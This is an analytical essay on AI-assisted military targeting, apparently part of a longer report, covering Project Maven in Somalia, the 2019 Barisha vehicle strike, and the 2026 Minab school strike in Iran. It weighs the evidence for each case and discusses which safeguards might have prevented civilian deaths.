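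The official figures are no more useful. According to the archived page, US forces had confirmed five civilian deaths in all those years. The Intercept (2020) reported that the looser targeting standards might lead the military to count more of the civilians it killed as combatants. At the time, US Africa Command was reviewing several past assessments in response to Airwars's evidence. Last year it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm, so outsiders cannot use its data to extend the comparison to the record number of strikes in 2026.

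According to Manson's book, the first models detected objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions with less than 30 percent accuracy, and at times less than 10 percent. Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept does not apply these figures to Somalia. Even if they did apply, they would not measure the danger to civilians, because they do not distinguish between errors with opposite effects, such as overlooking a fighter's truck and marking a farmer's truck as suspicious. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

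Asked about the study, Palantir said its "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war. It offered no figures. The article contains no response from the Pentagon, which rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that Maven made strikes in Somalia visibly safer, but it cannot establish that Maven made them more dangerous. A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. The published counts also don't separate misidentification from collateral damage, so they can't show which of CNA's proposed safeguards would have helped.

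### The vehicle at Barisha

The clearest known example of AI contributing to a disputed attack comes from Syria in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were focused on the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

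The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the US broadcaster NPR that the three were farm laborers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

If Barakat's account is true, this was a misidentification of the kind CNA calls misperception. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but people then took it for a threat, presumably because it was about 300 meters from the raid. CNA proposes alerts about overlooked people on the assumption that crews will then hold their fire. At Barisha, a similar alert gave the commander a new target, and without it the three men might have driven past.

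With troops on the ground nearby, there was no time to establish a pattern of life, but a closer look at the vehicle might have helped.

### Speed and scale in Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 was the first in which the US military reportedly used AI on a large scale to select targets. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. By March 11, US forces had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day.

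Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools could turn work that used to take hours or days "into seconds", and that humans would always make the final decision. Even if both statements are true, each target gets less attention if software produces targets faster and the number of people checking them stays the same. Albergotti reports a worry that reviewers will not keep up or will give in to pressure to approve targets. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report which warned that the mechanisms for human review were underfunded.

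The military is nevertheless making the Maven Smart System permanent. According to Bot Mutiny, the deputy defense secretary told Pentagon leaders earlier in 2026 that it would become a program of record, an established program with its own place in the budget.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war a missile destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Other counts go as high as 182.

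The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of it. Satellite images show that a wall separating them went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. Workers also removed the nearby watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field on the asphalt, and painted the walls blue and pink. The school had a website and years of online presence, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

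People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the main target database, had passed on data that labeled the building a military target. Central Command officers used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database. In a July letter, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited press reports that reviewers looked at the site several more times without updating the database. In a separate letter, Kaine (2026) wrote that the military kept "revalidating" the school as a target. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

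Three sources told CNN about later warnings on the platform used to develop targets, which carried repeated alerts that intelligence on sites in Iran was years out of date. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", which the sources said contributed directly to the strike.

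Much of this account depends on people who spoke anonymously.

| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The building had been a school for years | Satellite images and the school's website |
| A US missile hit it | Video of a Tomahawk beside the school, a missile that neither Iran nor Israel has; officials briefed on the inquiry |
| Old data labeled it as military | Officials briefed on the inquiry |
| An analyst noticed the school in 2019 | Press reports about the investigation |
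| Commanders bypassed warnings | Three anonymous sources |
| Who approved the target | Not public |
| Whether Maven suggested the target | Not public |

The reports also conflict. One source told the Washington Post that the target list identified the building as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether officers had confused the two. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, its age cannot be the whole explanation, because images from 2019 would already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. Either the label was older than the images, or nobody checked it against them.

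It is also unclear how thoroughly anyone checked the target before the attack. Under US doctrine, target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has confirmed that the target was vetted.

### The unreleased investigation and the UN's findings

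An officer from outside Central Command submitted the results of an investigation in April. Central Command held on to them and let only a handful of officers see the interviews with the people involved, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. As of early July, commanders had not ordered the DIA's usual in-depth review. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace this review, and that it was taking so long because the failures went back years and involved many layers. Trump doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

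The Pentagon had still not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The delay affects more than accountability, because commanders were still attacking targets in Iran while the details of the mistake were withheld.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its conclusions on September 17. It found that the strike was an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target, and that US attacks on the day of the strike amounted to war crimes. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. Human Rights Watch had argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

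The bypassed warnings are important to this legal question because Lewis used honest mistakes to argue for looking beyond the law. Minab is a poor example of such a mistake if senior officers knew that their data was years old, had time to check it and chose not to.

The mission also examined an attack on a sports complex in Lamerd on the same day. It judged the attack disproportionate because US forces had chosen a missile that scatters fragments over a wide area. In CNA's scheme this would be collateral damage. The relevant safeguard is choosing a weapon that suits the surroundings, since a better target database would not have helped.

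### Which safeguards might have worked

The Minab strike was a misidentification, since US forces apparently hit the building they were aiming at. CNA would call it misperception if officers believed the school was still part of the base, and misassociation if they had correct information about an arms depot but attached it to the wrong building. Updating the school's database entry would have corrected a misperception, but misassociation could have happened even with a perfect database.

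A person at the trigger could have done very little, because the crew that launches a Tomahawk does not see the target and has to trust the coordinates. This strongly supports Lewis's view that control has to begin earlier. But earlier control can also fail, as it did here, even though the earlier stages lasted for years and included several reviews.

A fresh pattern-of-life analysis would very probably have saved the school, because anyone who watched the building on a school morning would have seen children arriving. Planners would have needed a drone or frequent satellite images. They could not have watched all 1,000 targets this way, but they could have watched the buildings close to homes or public roads.

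**A change alert** might have worked, depending on which images it compared. The military already has software that compares satellite images, and Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally have asked for it if they had noticed something odd in the day or two before the strike. That order is backwards, because the software is most useful when people have noticed nothing. It would also have needed an image from before the wall went up, because a comparison between 2019 and 2026 would have shown little change at the school itself.

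A list of protected sites looks like the easiest safeguard. The system that CNA described in 2023 would require a school to report its location to the US government, which an Iranian school would have been very unlikely to do. But planners did not need the school's help to find it, as Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts now want software to check every target against services such as Google Maps. An enemy could list a fake school at a depot to protect it, so a match should lead to a human review and not to automatic removal from the target list.

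More time was available to check the targets. The senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war, and buildings stay in place, so they could be checked in advance. If a proper check takes an analyst two hours, a team of 50 could check 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. If that was too much, commanders could have left the doubtful targets for the second week.

The warnings in the platform were a safeguard of a kind, and they show the limits of CNA's alert tools. As far as is known, they covered only the age of the data and did not identify the building as a school. If most of the sites on the list had the same warning, and most of those were still military, commanders could easily have treated it as a formality. The automatic pause that Lewis and Ilachinski suggested might have been harder to ignore, but commanders in a hurry could presumably have overridden that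 too. Central Command had also reportedly lost most of its civilian harm team, though nobody knows whether a full team would have caught the error.

### AI's part in the Minab strike

Investigators considered whether AI was to blame, but officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and thought it was an ordinary human error. Their explanation has a precedent. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

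Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can search far more material than people can. That is plausible for searching the internet or comparing images. But Maven was in use, and no one has reported that it flagged the school. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who founded Project Maven, told the Washington Post that the biggest challenge is giving such systems current and accurate data.

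Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), but that does not rule out a role for Maven. A former senior defense official told the Post it would be surprising if the site had not been on a target list before the war. Maven could have taken the old entry from the database, ranked it highly and shown it alongside targets that analysts had checked that week. The software would have worked as designed, and an officer who trusted the display too much, a danger CNA pointed out in 2018, would have had less reason to ask how old the entry was.

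The links between the systems are also unclear. A former official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said analysts build target databases on the Maven Smart System, and an entry may then go unreviewed until someone considers a strike. If so, the alerts that commanders bypassed may have appeared in Maven, but no public account names the platform that showed them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

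AI may also have contributed simply by speeding up the work. Without Maven, Central Command might have attacked fewer sites on the first day and checked each more carefully, or it might have used the same old list and hit the school anyway. The military could judge which is more likely from its own records, which should show where each target came from, when someone last verified it and how long reviewers spent on it. With those records and a count of the strikes that harmed civilians, it could also compare targets that Maven suggested with targets that analysts chose without it. No such comparison is public for any war.
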